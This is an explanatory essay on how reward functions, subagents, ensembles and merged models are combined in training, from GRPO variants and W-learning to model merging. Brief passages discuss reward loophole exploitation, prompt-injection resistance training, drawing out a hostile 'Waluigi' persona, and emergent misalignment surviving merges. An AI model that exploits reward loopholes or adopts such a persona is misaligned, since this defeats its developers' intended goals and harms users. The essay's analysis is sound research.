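The rewards were fixed scoring functions, so they couldn't strategically exaggerate. The language model learned to exploit the loophole, and the arithmetic of GRPO reinforced this behavior. The results show that one reward dominated training because of its scale. They don't show that Llama contained a readability subagent that defeated an accuracy subagent, since this kind of training could leave a network with no internal conflict.

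### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO instead subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately before adding the results. A system can also normalise rewards this way when it chooses an action, but here the normalisation affects only training. For the four translations above, the advantages become −0.41, 0.37, 0.28 and −0.24. Training now favours translations 2 and 3, which do reasonably well on both rewards, over the two extremes.

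With n uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 1/√n with the new advantage, whatever its scale. The rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 would both have a correlation of 0.71. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the advantages, so MO-GRPO removes the scale and zero point of S3's numbers, which are exactly what S3's choices can't reveal.

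In the table, MO-GRPO had the highest win rate for every model, and its accuracy never fell below the untrained model's. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, in which they measured each reward's average and spread once, on older data, and used those figures throughout training. This prevented the problem almost as well, so a sensible scale seems to matter more than recalculating it for every group. However, the right figures vary with the kind of text, and fixed ones may make training unstable when the material changes.

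*Two is better than one* (2026) compares the two orders of steps on a small Qwen model with all other settings held fixed. One reward combined agreement among answers with correct formatting, and the other measured the model's confidence in its own answers. When the researchers added the raw rewards, accuracy peaked early and then gradually fell. When they normalised the rewards separately, accuracy stayed at its peak, which was 73.0% on a set of school maths problems.

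When rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can also leave the model almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions using two rewards, a quality score that tends to prefer long answers and a score for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but cut its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where they had started. The researchers regard this as the right outcome when both goals matter and conflict, but a developer who wanted a better model would have gained little from the training.

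### GDPO, DVAO and CorrGRPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the same method for a different reason, which is that GRPO discards information. Suppose a model writes two answers and there are two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the other answer passes both, the advantages stay the same, even though the gap in total reward has doubled. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the advantages in the second case become −1.41 and 1.41. It then normalises the totals across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the training steps larger.

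The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, trained a small Qwen model to call software tools. With GDPO, its accuracy was 32.8% and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. They also trained a small DeepSeek model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes). On problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, it scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before training, it had scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were too long. GDPO reduced that share to 6.5%.

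The maths experiments also showed that a reward can dominate because it is easy to earn. Under both methods, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference in a larger DeepSeek model, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit on length. Normalisation equalises how strongly the rewards push the model, but it may be able to earn one with a small change in behaviour, while earning the other requires getting better at mathematics.

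In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) found problems with both orders. Adding the raw rewards before normalising produces larger advantages on average, which can make training unstable. Normalising each reward before adding them relies on fixed weights and ignores how the rewards relate to one another. Their method, DVAO, multiplies each separately normalised reward by its standard deviation within the group, to give more weight to rewards that clearly distinguish good answers from bad ones.

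This largely undoes the separate normalisation, because dividing a reward by its standard deviation and then multiplying by it again restores the original spread. Jiang and colleagues prove that DVAO has the same numerator as GRPO and a denominator at least as large. For independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 and equal weights, GRPO divides their sum by 5.10 and DVAO divides it by 6. DVAO therefore takes smaller steps, but within the group the rewards' correlations with the combined advantage are still 0.20 and 0.98, so the reward with the larger spread continues to dominate it.

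DVAO nevertheless did well in tests by its designers, who work at Alibaba. For Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 42.2% with DVAO and 39.0% with a plain sum of rewards, and 99.9% of DVAO's answers met the length limit. GDPO scored only 13.4%, below the untrained model's 25.8%, although 97.8% of its answers met the limit. The length reward seems to have taken over, but equalising the rewards can't be the whole explanation, because separate normalisation without GDPO's batch step reached 38.8%. Every reward in DVAO's tests lay between 0 and 1, so none could gain much from inflated units, an advantage that S1 and S2 lacked.

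*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard deviation of the total reward, which GRPO divides by to compute advantages. The variance of the total depends on each reward's own variance and on the covariance of every pair, so a reward with a large scale can dominate it. In an example with three rewards, one accounts for 91.1% of the variance even though it has little correlation with the other two, which nearly duplicate each other. CorrGRPO calculates the denominator from correlations, which don't depend on scale. It therefore reduces the advantages when rewards overlap, even if the overlapping rewards are small.

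A Qwen model with seven billion parameters solved 24.1% of a set of programming problems when trained with CorrGRPO, 16.2% with GDPO and 15.8% with GRPO. Hu and colleagues also trained agents to finish tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. On a measure combining both goals, a smaller Qwen model scored 89.6% with CorrGRPO and 60.1% with GRPO, but Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower with CorrGRPO (79.6%) than with GRPO (80.3%).

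However, CorrGRPO does not change the sum of the rewards. It multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive factor, so the rewards still push the model in the same direction for that prompt. The factor only changes how much each prompt affects training. CorrGRPO and DVAO can therefore improve training without preventing a large reward from outweighing a small one. The agent-security test was also a poor test of such domination, because each of its two rewards was either 0 or 1.

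### When equal influence is the wrong aim

Separate normalisation gives a reward the same influence whether the differences between its scores are large or trivial. Suppose two answers get style scores of 0.500 and 0.502, and the difference is only noise. After normalisation the scores become −1 and 1, just as they would if they had been 0 and 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for GRPO, the minimum error in the estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, other things being equal. Ichihara and colleagues accept that equal weights can be a mistake when some rewards are less reliable than others. DVAO avoids amplifying such small differences, but Jiang and colleagues warn that it can give too much weight to a reward whose variance is large because of noise.

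Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, dropped the division by the standard deviation for this reason. They also multiplied their quality and diversity rewards instead of adding them, because in a sum the reward with the larger scale could take priority. With a product, multiplying every quality score by 100 multiplies every answer's total by 100, so their order doesn't change. However, either reward can still act as a veto, because a zero on one makes the product zero regardless of the other.

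A reward that the model has almost fully earned can also keep too much influence. When nearly all answers have the right format, their format rewards differ little, but normalisation enlarges the differences. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GDPO prefers a less correct answer because of its formatting. The paper's correction multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the fraction of the possible reward that the model already earns on average and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 1, a format reward at 95% of its maximum keeps 5% of its weight, while a correctness reward at 40% keeps 60%.

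In effect, this makes every reward satiable. In maths experiments, it improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on AIME problems. But it needs a known maximum for each reward, so it can't be applied to an unbounded reward.

Separate normalisation also lets minor rewards dilute the main one. With five uncorrelated rewards, correctness has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage, the same as each of the other four. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training runs, reports four attempts with variants of GDPO, none of which beat the existing method. It attributes two of the failures to the other rewards diluting the main signal. Of the other two runs, one was unstable and one ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence against GDPO in general.

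The difficulty is clearest in a safety case, such as the earlier chatbot whose helpfulness and style parts each gave 0.8 to a recipe for a nerve agent, while its harm part gave it −100. Suppose the model writes that recipe once and refuses seven times, and each refusal scores 0 on all three parts. GRPO adds the scores before normalising, so the recipe's total is −98.4 and its advantage is −2.65. Under separate normalisation, the recipe gets 2.65 for helpfulness, 2.65 for style and −2.65 for harm, so its advantage is 2.65 and training makes it more likely. Raising the penalty to a million would not change this, because normalisation removes the penalty's size, which was the harm part's only indication of how high the stakes are.

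Developers can restore the priority by giving the lesser rewards only when an answer meets the more important goal. If the chatbot gets helpfulness and style rewards only for harmless answers, the recipe scores 0 on both, and only the −2.65 for harm remains. Liu and colleagues tested such a condition by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, the larger DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers grew from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* also recommends making minor rewards depend on correctness.

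Normalisation can also be combined with deliberate priorities. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which presents a system for judging the safety of AI agents, rewards a model for identifying how an agent failed, what harm resulted and where the risk came from. The model receives none of these rewards if it omits its analysis. GDPO normalises the three rewards, which are then given weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, with the largest for real-world harm. Because the normalised rewards share a common scale, the weights reflect the developers' priorities rather than differences in units.

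## A simulated creature in which the strongest drive takes control

A system can let one subagent act at a time and switch between them, instead of using a weighted sum to mix every subagent's preferences into every decision. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of behaviour, but a programmer decided when one layer should override another. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, replaced the programmer's decision with a competition between several subagents, or drives, that share one simulated body. At each step, every drive proposes an action with a number called its W-value, and the body carries out the proposal with the highest W-value.

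Suppose a creature has one drive to collect food and another to hide in its nest. The hiding drive always proposes going to the nest, with a W-value of 9. The food drive's W-value is 10 when the creature is empty-handed and 5 when it is carrying food. The creature therefore goes out, picks up food and brings it home, although neither drive has information about the other.

### How a drive learns what it stands to lose

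Each drive has its own reward function and learns through Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The Q-value Q(x, a) estimates the total reward the drive will get if the body takes action a in state x and the drive chooses every action after that. Later rewards count for less. If the action brings a reward r and leads to state y, the drive moves its estimate towards

r + γ max Q(y, b)

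where γ is a discount factor below 1 and the maximum is over the actions b available in y.

A drive's W-value measures how much it loses when the body does something else. Whenever another drive wins, drive i makes this update:

Wᵢ(x) ← (1 − α)Wᵢ(x) + α[Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(y, b))]

Here aᵢ is the action the drive proposed, and rᵢ and y are the reward and state that resulted from the winner's action. The bracket is the reward the drive expected minus what it got. For example, a food drive might expect 5, get no reward, and end up in a state where its best Q-value is 4. With γ = 0.7, that state is worth 2.8, so the loss is 5 − 2.8 = 2.2. The learning rate α takes the values 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so W is the average of the losses so far.

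The winner's W-value stays fixed. If it were updated too, it would fall towards zero, because a drive loses nothing when its preferred action is taken, and control would keep changing hands forever. But because the winner's W-value is fixed, a drive whose W-value happens to start too high can keep control of a state where it has nothing to lose. Humphrys therefore started all W-values at zero or below.

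### Why S3 needs only half as large a K

In the example with S1, S2 and S3, suppose the system makes a single choice, so that each subagent's Q-values are simply its utilities. S1 and S2 propose A, and S3 proposes B. At K = 1, with all W-values at zero and S3 in the lead, the competition runs as follows:

1. The system picks B. S1 and S2 each get 0.1 instead of 0.8, so their W-values rise to 0.7.
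2. S1 takes the lead and the system picks A. S2 loses nothing, but S3 gets 0.5 instead of 1, so its W-value becomes 0.5.
3. S3's 0.5 is below S1's 0.7, so S1 stays in the lead and the system keeps picking A.

For other values of K, S3 loses 0.5K under A, so it wins when 0.5K exceeds 0.7, or K exceeds 1.4. This is half the threshold of 2.8 for adding utilities, because W-learning compares individual losses instead of summing them. Adding more subagents like S1 and S2 would raise the threshold under addition but leave it at 1.4 under W-learning.

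Multiplying all of a drive's rewards by 100 multiplies its Q-values by 100, and therefore its losses and W-values too, but the drive still proposes the same actions. Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the W-values. A drive that gets 10 for success and 9 otherwise is weaker than one that gets 2 and 0, because its rewards differ by only 1 instead of 2.

In *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)*, a chapter of a 1997 doctoral thesis, Humphrys deliberately keeps the differences in scale between drives. A creature may need a strong predator-avoiding drive, with a reward of −10 for seeing a predator, or a weak one, with a reward of −0.1. Humphrys considers dividing each drive's losses by their standard deviation but rejects the idea. The drives would still be unequal, but their inequalities would be permanent, so a designer could no longer strengthen or weaken a drive by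 changing its rewards.

However, the rewards are bounded between r_min and r_max, so no W-value can exceed (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.6, that limit is 2.5. An unbounded utility function would remove this protection.

The drive with the most to lose doesn't always win. Humphrys gives an example in which drive 1 loses 3 when drive 2 leads, drive 2 loses 9 when drive 3 leads, and no drive loses anything otherwise. If drive 2 leads first, drive 1 overtakes it with a W-value of 3 and keeps the lead. Drive 3 never leads, so drive 2 never incurs its loss of 9. If drive 3 leads first, drive 2 wins with a W-value of 9.

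### The creature and its predator

Humphrys first tested the rule on a creature in a ten-by-ten grid whose edges wrapped around. The grid held a nest, four pieces of food and a predator that moved at random. The creature could carry one piece of food at a time and had 50 steps to bring as much as possible back to the nest. One of its three drives was rewarded for picking up food, another for reaching the nest and the third for losing sight of the predator.

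A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates, set the sizes of the rewards. It scored each creature on the food it brought home and the predators it met. The table shows the best creature found for each of three weights given to meeting a predator relative to bringing home a piece of food. The gap is the difference between a drive's two possible rewards.

| | Meeting counts as much as food, or less | Meeting counts 10 times as much | Meeting counts 100 times as much |
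|---|---|---|---|
| Food drive's gap | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Nest drive's gap | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Predator drive's gap | 0.17 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| States won by food drive | 49% | 35% | 20% |
| States won by nest drive | 35% | 16% | 16% |
| States won by predator drive | 16% | 49% | 63% |
| Food brought home per run | 3.65 | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| Predator meetings per run | 0.41 | 0.015 | 0.000 |

No drive took over entirely. In the last column the predator drive's gap is twelve times the nest drive's, yet the creature still brought home 2.6 pieces of food per run. When no predator is in sight, the predator drive's reward depends little on which drive chooses the action, so the other drives control the creature in those states.

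The nest drive in the first creature did well for another reason. It won about a third of the states, although its gap was less than a tenth of the food drive's. The food drive couldn't sense the nest, and once the creature was carrying food, it had to get rid of that food before the drive could earn another reward. The food drive therefore did better with the nest drive in charge than its own predicted result from acting alone, so its W-values in those states were negative, between −0.008 and −0.098. Multiplying the food drive's rewards by 100 would only make these values more negative. Inflating a drive's rewards helps it in states where it loses by being overruled, but a drive that depends on another's skills gains from being overruled in some states.

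The percentages can understate a strong drive's control, though. If a weak drive proposes the same action the strong one would have, the strong one loses nothing and lets the weak one win the state. A strong drive could therefore have its preferred action taken in every state while winning very few of them.

### The house robot

In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) moved to a harder problem, a simulated robot that vacuums a house, puts out fires, follows strangers and keeps out of the family's way. The robot's overall score rose, for example, by five points for putting out fire on a square and by one for picking up dirt, and fell by one for obstructing a family member. The robot had eight drives, and a genetic algorithm again searched for their reward sizes, with a population of 60 over 30 generations, this time judging each combination by the overall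 score.

In the best combination under W-learning, the dirt drive had a reward of 0.93, the fire drive and the family-avoiding drive 0.67 each, and the stranger-following drive 0.60. The drive to return to the charging plug had a reward of only 0.01. It never needed to win, because a drive to head for the middle of open areas (0.41) took the robot past the plug often enough. A drive to identify unknown people had a reward of 0.54 but left nearly all its states to the stranger-following drive, which approached the same people.

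A wall-following drive also ended up at 0.01. Humphrys describes what would happen if it had a large reward and every other drive had 0.001. It would have the highest W-value in almost every state, and the robot would spend all its time standing still with a wall in view. This was an illustration rather than an experiment, but it follows directly from the arithmetic. If a designer raised one drive's reward by hand, that drive would first win the one or two states it needs most, then gradually more, until it dominated the robot.

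The drives stayed in balance because the search discarded any combination in which one drive ruined the overall score. The experiments therefore don't show that W-learning resists extreme values.

### Comparing the ways of choosing a winner

A simpler rule than W-learning lets the drive with the highest Q-value choose the action, regardless of what the other drives would lose. Humphrys tests this rule in *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)* and explains its weakness with an example of two drives. The first drive has Q-values of 1.1 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, while the second has 0 and 0.9. The robot takes action 1 because 1.1 is the highest value, and the second drive gets 0. Under W-learning the robot takes action 2, because the first drive loses only 0.1 from that choice, while the second would lose 0.9 from action 1.

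The difference can determine whether S3 gets B. When K = 100 and the earlier option C (99.5 for S3 and 0.9 for each of the others) is also available, S1 and S2 propose C. S3 would lose 0.5 under C, while S1 would lose 0.8 under B, so W-learning picks C even though S3's values are much larger. The highest-value rule picks B. With only the original options, the K at which S3 gets B depends on the rule and the number of moderate subagents, as follows.

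| Rule | Two moderate subagents | A thousand moderate subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Q-value acts | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Largest loss acts | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Highest total utility | 2.8 | 1,400 |

Under the highest-value rule, S3 wins even at K = 1. Adding a constant to all its rewards could also make it win under this rule, but would have no effect under W-learning.

The house robot's scores don't follow this ranking neatly. They are points per 100 steps for the best version Humphrys found of each method.

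| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One Q-learner trained on the overall score | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning, each drive sensing part of the state | 13.4 |
| Separate drives, with a switch trained on the overall score | 13.6 |
| W-learning, with W-values based on the full state | 14.9 |
| Highest Q-value acts | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

Negotiated W-learning runs a new competition at every step. Each drive looks up its own Q-value for the leader's action and computes its loss directly instead of learning it from experience. The competition took 2.3 rounds on average to settle. Plain W-learning did worse, partly because its drives had too little information. The fire drive couldn't predict when the dirt drive would oppose it, so it used one average W-value whether it stood to lose a lot or nothing. Humphrys suggests that the highest-value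 rule scored well because the house rarely presented conflicts like the one between actions 1 and 2. When the first drive was nearly indifferent between two actions, they were usually moves in similar directions, so the choice made little difference to the second drive either.

Humphrys described two collective methods, which maximise the drives' total Q-values or minimise their total losses, but he never tested either, so the case against them is theoretical. Suppose a recharging drive will lose 5 if the battery runs flat, and six other drives will each lose 1 if the robot goes to the charger. Letting the battery run flat gives the smaller total loss, 5 rather than 6, but afterwards no drive will achieve anything. W-learning sends the robot to the charger because the recharging drive has the most to lose.

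Ignoring how many drives are on each side can also lead to a large total loss. A drive that stands to lose 5 can impose a loss of 4.9 on each of the six others, 29.4 in all. Humphrys thought this would be rare, because when one drive stands to lose a lot, the others usually don't. That is plausible for hunger and fire, but a drive with inflated values always stands to lose a lot.

Humphrys's *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)* proposes a further refinement, which is to compare all available actions, including ones no drive proposed, and take the one that minimizes the largest loss to any drive. This allows real compromises, but one drive can still take over if the differences between its Q-values are big enough.

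### Subagents that expect to stay in control

Q-learning has a flaw when several subagents share a body, because the term max Q(y, b) assumes that the subagent will choose all later actions, when another may choose some of them. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studied a system in which each subagent reports a Q-value for every action and a central arbiter picks the action with the highest total. It showed that the whole system can behave suboptimally if the subagents use Q-learning.

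For example, suppose a robot stands between two goals. Going left gives S1 a reward of 1 and ends the task, and going right does the same for S2. The robot can also wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, S1 values waiting at 0.9 because its estimate assumes the robot will go left next, and S2 values it at 0.9 because its estimate assumes the robot will go right. The two values for waiting add up to 1.8, while those for going left or right add up to only 1, so the robot waits forever.

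Russell and Zimdars remedy this by having each subagent learn with Sarsa, a method that updates on the action the system actually takes next. If the robot keeps waiting, both subagents learn that waiting is worth nothing, and the arbiter picks a goal. The system can then reach the best policy for the sum of the rewards. But because the rewards are still summed, a large enough K still gives S3 control.

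W-learning would not freeze in this example, because neither subagent proposes waiting, but Humphrys's refinement would, because each subagent loses only 0.1 by waiting. W-values also rest on the mistaken assumption that a drive overruled once will be obeyed afterwards, so they may be far smaller than the loss to a drive that the others overrule at every step.

### Why no arbiter is ideal

All these rules compare one subagent's numbers with another's. In *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (2006), Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argue that this makes sense when the modules pursue a single goal, but that modules in real problems often have different and conflicting goals. They adapt Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, to show that no arbiter can then meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are at least three actions. It should:

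- work for any preferences the modules might have;
- prefer one action to another if every module does;
- compare two actions without regard to how the modules score a third;
- ignore the units in which each module expresses its rewards;
- give no module the power to dictate every decision.

W-learning and summing both violate the condition about units, which is how S3 gains control. Dividing each subagent's losses by the range of its Q-values satisfies that condition but violates the one about third actions. In the original example, S1's loss of 0.7 becomes 0.875 and S3's becomes 0.5, so A wins. Adding a disastrous option D, which no subagent would ever propose, gives S3 control. S1 and S2 score D at −99.2 and S3 scores it at 0, so the range for S1 and S2 grows to 100, their losses shrink to 0.007, and S3 gets B.

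Bhat and colleagues suggest treating arbitration as scheduling, with explicit trade-offs between modules. If a designer gave S3 a third of the time, for instance, it would choose a third of the actions whatever the value of K. The designer would have to set that share without using the rewards as a guide, and a fixed timetable may put the wrong module in charge during an emergency.

Humphrys studied the comparison problem in small simulated worlds. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) addresses it for modules built from deep neural networks, which different people may have written with mismatched reward scales. The language-model methods of 2025 and 2026, such as MO-GRPO and GDPO, deal with mismatched scales during training and produce one network with no separate Q-values for each reward. This makes later corrections harder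 than in the house robot, where Humphrys could weaken a drive by multiplying its stored Q-values by a smaller number and rerunning the competition, without retraining the drive.

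## Networks combined by averaging weights or pooling probabilities

Developers can also train several networks separately and then combine them. They can have the networks vote on actions, pool the probabilities the networks give to each action, or average the networks' weights (the numbers that training adjusts). How much a large K helps S3 depends on the method.

### Votes and pools

In reinforcement learning, an ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task separately and then act together. In the simplest kind, each network votes for the action it rates highest, and the ensemble takes the action with the most votes. The size of K makes no difference, as in the earlier majority vote between S1, S2 and S3. A network that gives its top action a probability of 0.999999 has no more influence than one that gives its top action 0.51.

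Votes can split, however. If two networks vote to steer slightly left, two vote to steer sharply left and three vote to steer right, the car goes right even though four of the seven voted to steer left.

Pooling uses the probabilities themselves. The arithmetic pool averages the members' probabilities for each option. The geometric pool is the rule that Lee and colleagues use to combine subagents:

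P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here the β's are the members' weights, which add up to one, and dividing by Z makes the pooled probabilities do the same. (The Nash product in bargaining theory is also geometric, but it multiplies gains in utility.)

Suppose three members with equal weights decide whether to take an action. Two give it a probability of 0.5, and the third opposes it more and more strongly.

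| Third member's probability | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.000001 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Under geometric pooling, the third member can effectively veto an outcome, because it can bring the pooled probability arbitrarily close to zero by lowering its own. Under arithmetic pooling, it can't bring the pooled probability below 0.33. If every member had to give each outcome a probability of at least 0.01, the geometric pool in this example could not fall below 0.18.

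When there are only two options, extreme support is just as powerful as extreme opposition, because a member that gives the action 0.999 gives the alternative 0.001. This raises the action's probability in the geometric pool to 0.91. Extreme support has far less effect when there are many options, because the supporter has to outweigh all the alternatives. For example, if two members rate 1,001 actions equally, and the third gives one action 0.999 and divides the remainder evenly among the others, that action gets only 0.09 in the geometric pool, compared with 0.33 in the arithmetic pool. The third member would have to give it 0.999999999 to raise it to 0.91 in the geometric pool.

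A network with a large K can easily produce numbers like that. Networks usually give each option a score and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. If S1, S2 and S3 use their utilities as scores, the results are as follows.

| Rule | K = 1 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | A wins | A wins |
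| Probability of B, arithmetic pool | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Probability of B, geometric pool | 0.33 | Over 0.9999999 |

In the geometric pool, the logarithm of each option's probability is the weighted average of the members' scores plus a constant. Geometric pooling is therefore equivalent to a weighted sum of utilities, and B overtakes A at the same threshold as before, K = 2.8. In the arithmetic pool, S3 can add at most a third to B's probability, because its weight is a third and it can't give B a probability above 1.

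That limit is a drawback when the extreme member is right. Suppose the chatbot's helpfulness and style parts each assign the nerve-agent recipe a probability of 0.9, and its harm part assigns 0.000001. The arithmetic pool would produce the recipe 60% of the time and the geometric pool 4% of the time.

### When every subagent gains from being combined

Lee and colleagues define an agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Under this definition, the units of utility can't be chosen freely, because multiplying an agent's scores by 100 makes the agent much more decisive. On its own, S3 would pick B 51% of the time at K = 1 and almost always at K = 100.

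A subagent gains from joining a group if its expected utility is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own:

Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) > Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

When there are only two outcomes, two subagents that disagree can't both gain. For example, if one gives outcome A a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.6, the equal-weight pool gives it 0.71. Both favour A, so the second subagent gains because A is more likely than if it acted alone, and the first loses because A is less likely.

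With three or more possible outcomes, every subagent can gain. For example, two subagents in a chatbot might agree that it should usually answer plainly but disagree about the alternatives.

| | Plain answer | Joke | Lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Subagent 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Geometric pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |

Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.358 to −0.318. Each gets less of its second choice and more of its last, but the extra plain answers more than make up for this. Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist for any number of subagents. They also prove that the arithmetic pool can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off. They compare this pool to a random dictatorship, which picks one member at random and follows that member's preferences. If it picks a member whose preferences strongly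 oppose everyone else's, the others lose heavily.

Lee and colleagues show that, even under the geometric pool, some sets of subagents include at least one that loses no matter which positive weights the group uses. A subagent that gains can also contain parts that lose.

The criterion detects a takeover in the running example. At K = 100, S1's expected utility falls from −1.03 on its own to −1.37 in the pool, while S3 loses almost nothing. But the criterion doesn't prevent a takeover, since nothing in the pooling formula stops S3, and a trained network has no separate S1 that could leave.

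### Suppressed personas

Lee and colleagues use the same model to make a claim about the "Waluigi effect", named after the antagonistic counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Training a language model to have a good trait, such as helpfulness, can make it easier to draw out the opposite trait with a suitable prompt. They treat the helpful persona, Luigi, and the hostile one, Waluigi, as subagents in a geometric pool.

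Suppose a developer increases Luigi's weight but keeps the model's overall behaviour close to what it was. Lee and colleagues prove that Waluigi's weight must rise to compensate if Waluigi is the only subagent opposed to Luigi, no other subagent loses weight, and the increase in Luigi's weight is large enough relative to the permitted change in behaviour. Waluigi's weight need not rise if the developer lets the model's behaviour change more or takes weight from another subagent that resembles Luigi.

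They also compare two ways of making bad outcomes less likely when each can change the model's behaviour by only the same small amount. To a first approximation, drawing out Waluigi and then suppressing it works better than only strengthening Luigi. If this holds for real models, a developer might do better to expose and suppress a hostile subagent than to only strengthen a friendly one. But both results are theorems about a mathematical model, not measurements of chatbots, so they don't establish that any particular chatbot contains a Waluigi.

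### How one contributor can determine an average

Averaging weights produces a single network with no separate members left to vote. Similar averaging happens when many computers, called workers, share the job of training a network. Each worker proposes a change to the weights, and a central server usually averages the proposals. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) asked what happens if a worker is Byzantine, meaning that its proposal is arbitrary, perhaps because of a stalled process or biased data.

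They proved that no linear combination of the proposals can tolerate even one Byzantine worker. If the server computes λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ, where none of the λ's is zero, the result will be any given vector U whenever the last worker proposes

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

For example, if two workers propose changes of 1 and 1.2 to some weight and a third proposes −17.2, the average is −5. If the third worker's λ is reduced, it can still have the same effect by proposing a larger change, just as S3 can still prevail with a smaller weight in a sum if K is larger.

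The median of the same three numbers is 1. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the median always lies within the range of the sound workers' values when more than half the workers are sound. A faulty worker can shift the median within that range, but once its number is outside the range, making it more extreme has no further effect.

A network has millions or billions of weights, and there are several ways to extend the median to so many numbers:

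- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately. According to *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026), its guaranteed error bound grows with the square root of the number of weights.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposals. Each proposal pulls on it with the same strength however far away it is. *Federated Independent Component Analysis via Spectral Alignment and Robust Aggregation* (2025) notes that up to half the inputs can be arbitrary without much affecting the result.
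- Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues devised, picks one of the proposals. If there are n workers and up to f may be faulty, it adds up each proposal's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the proposal with the smallest total.

Suppose five workers, one of them possibly faulty, propose 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and −17. Krum adds up the squared distances from each proposal to its two nearest neighbours and picks the proposal with the lowest total. The total is 0.02 for 1.1 and about 652 for −17, so Krum picks 1.1. Its guarantee requires the number of workers to be greater than 2f + 2, where f is the number of faulty workers, so three subagents would be too few to tolerate even one faulty member.

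All these rules work best when the sound contributors are estimating the same thing, because a distant proposal is then probably wrong. Hospitals training models for the same diagnosis come close to this. *Self-supervised Normality Learning and Divergence Vector-guided Model Merging* (2025) combined hospitals' models for detecting heart defects in fetal ultrasound videos, using a geometric median to limit the influence of small or biased datasets. But if a developer combines nine models trained to be helpful with one trained to refuse dangerous requests, the safety model is the outlier, and a median may discard the refusal behavior it was meant to add.

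### Merging a misaligned model with others

Model merging usually starts with several copies of one base model, each trained further, or fine-tuned, on a different task. Subtracting the base model's weights from a copy's weights gives that copy's task vector, which is the change fine-tuning made. Developers combine the task vectors and add the result to the base model's weights, which takes much less computation than training one model on all the tasks.

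In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, as Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) recount in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*.

More recent experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what the other models are like. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied models fine-tuned on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. This narrow training also makes a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about boredom or a difficult spouse. They merged such models either with a benign partner, whose task vector they rescaled to the same size, or with another misaligned model. The table shows how much of this broad misalignment remained after merging in Qwen2.5-14B. For two misaligned models, 100% is the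 average of their separate rates, weighted by their shares in the merge.

| Partner's share of the merge | Benign partner | Misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 89% |
| 30% | 37% | 83% |
| 50% | 1% | 95% |

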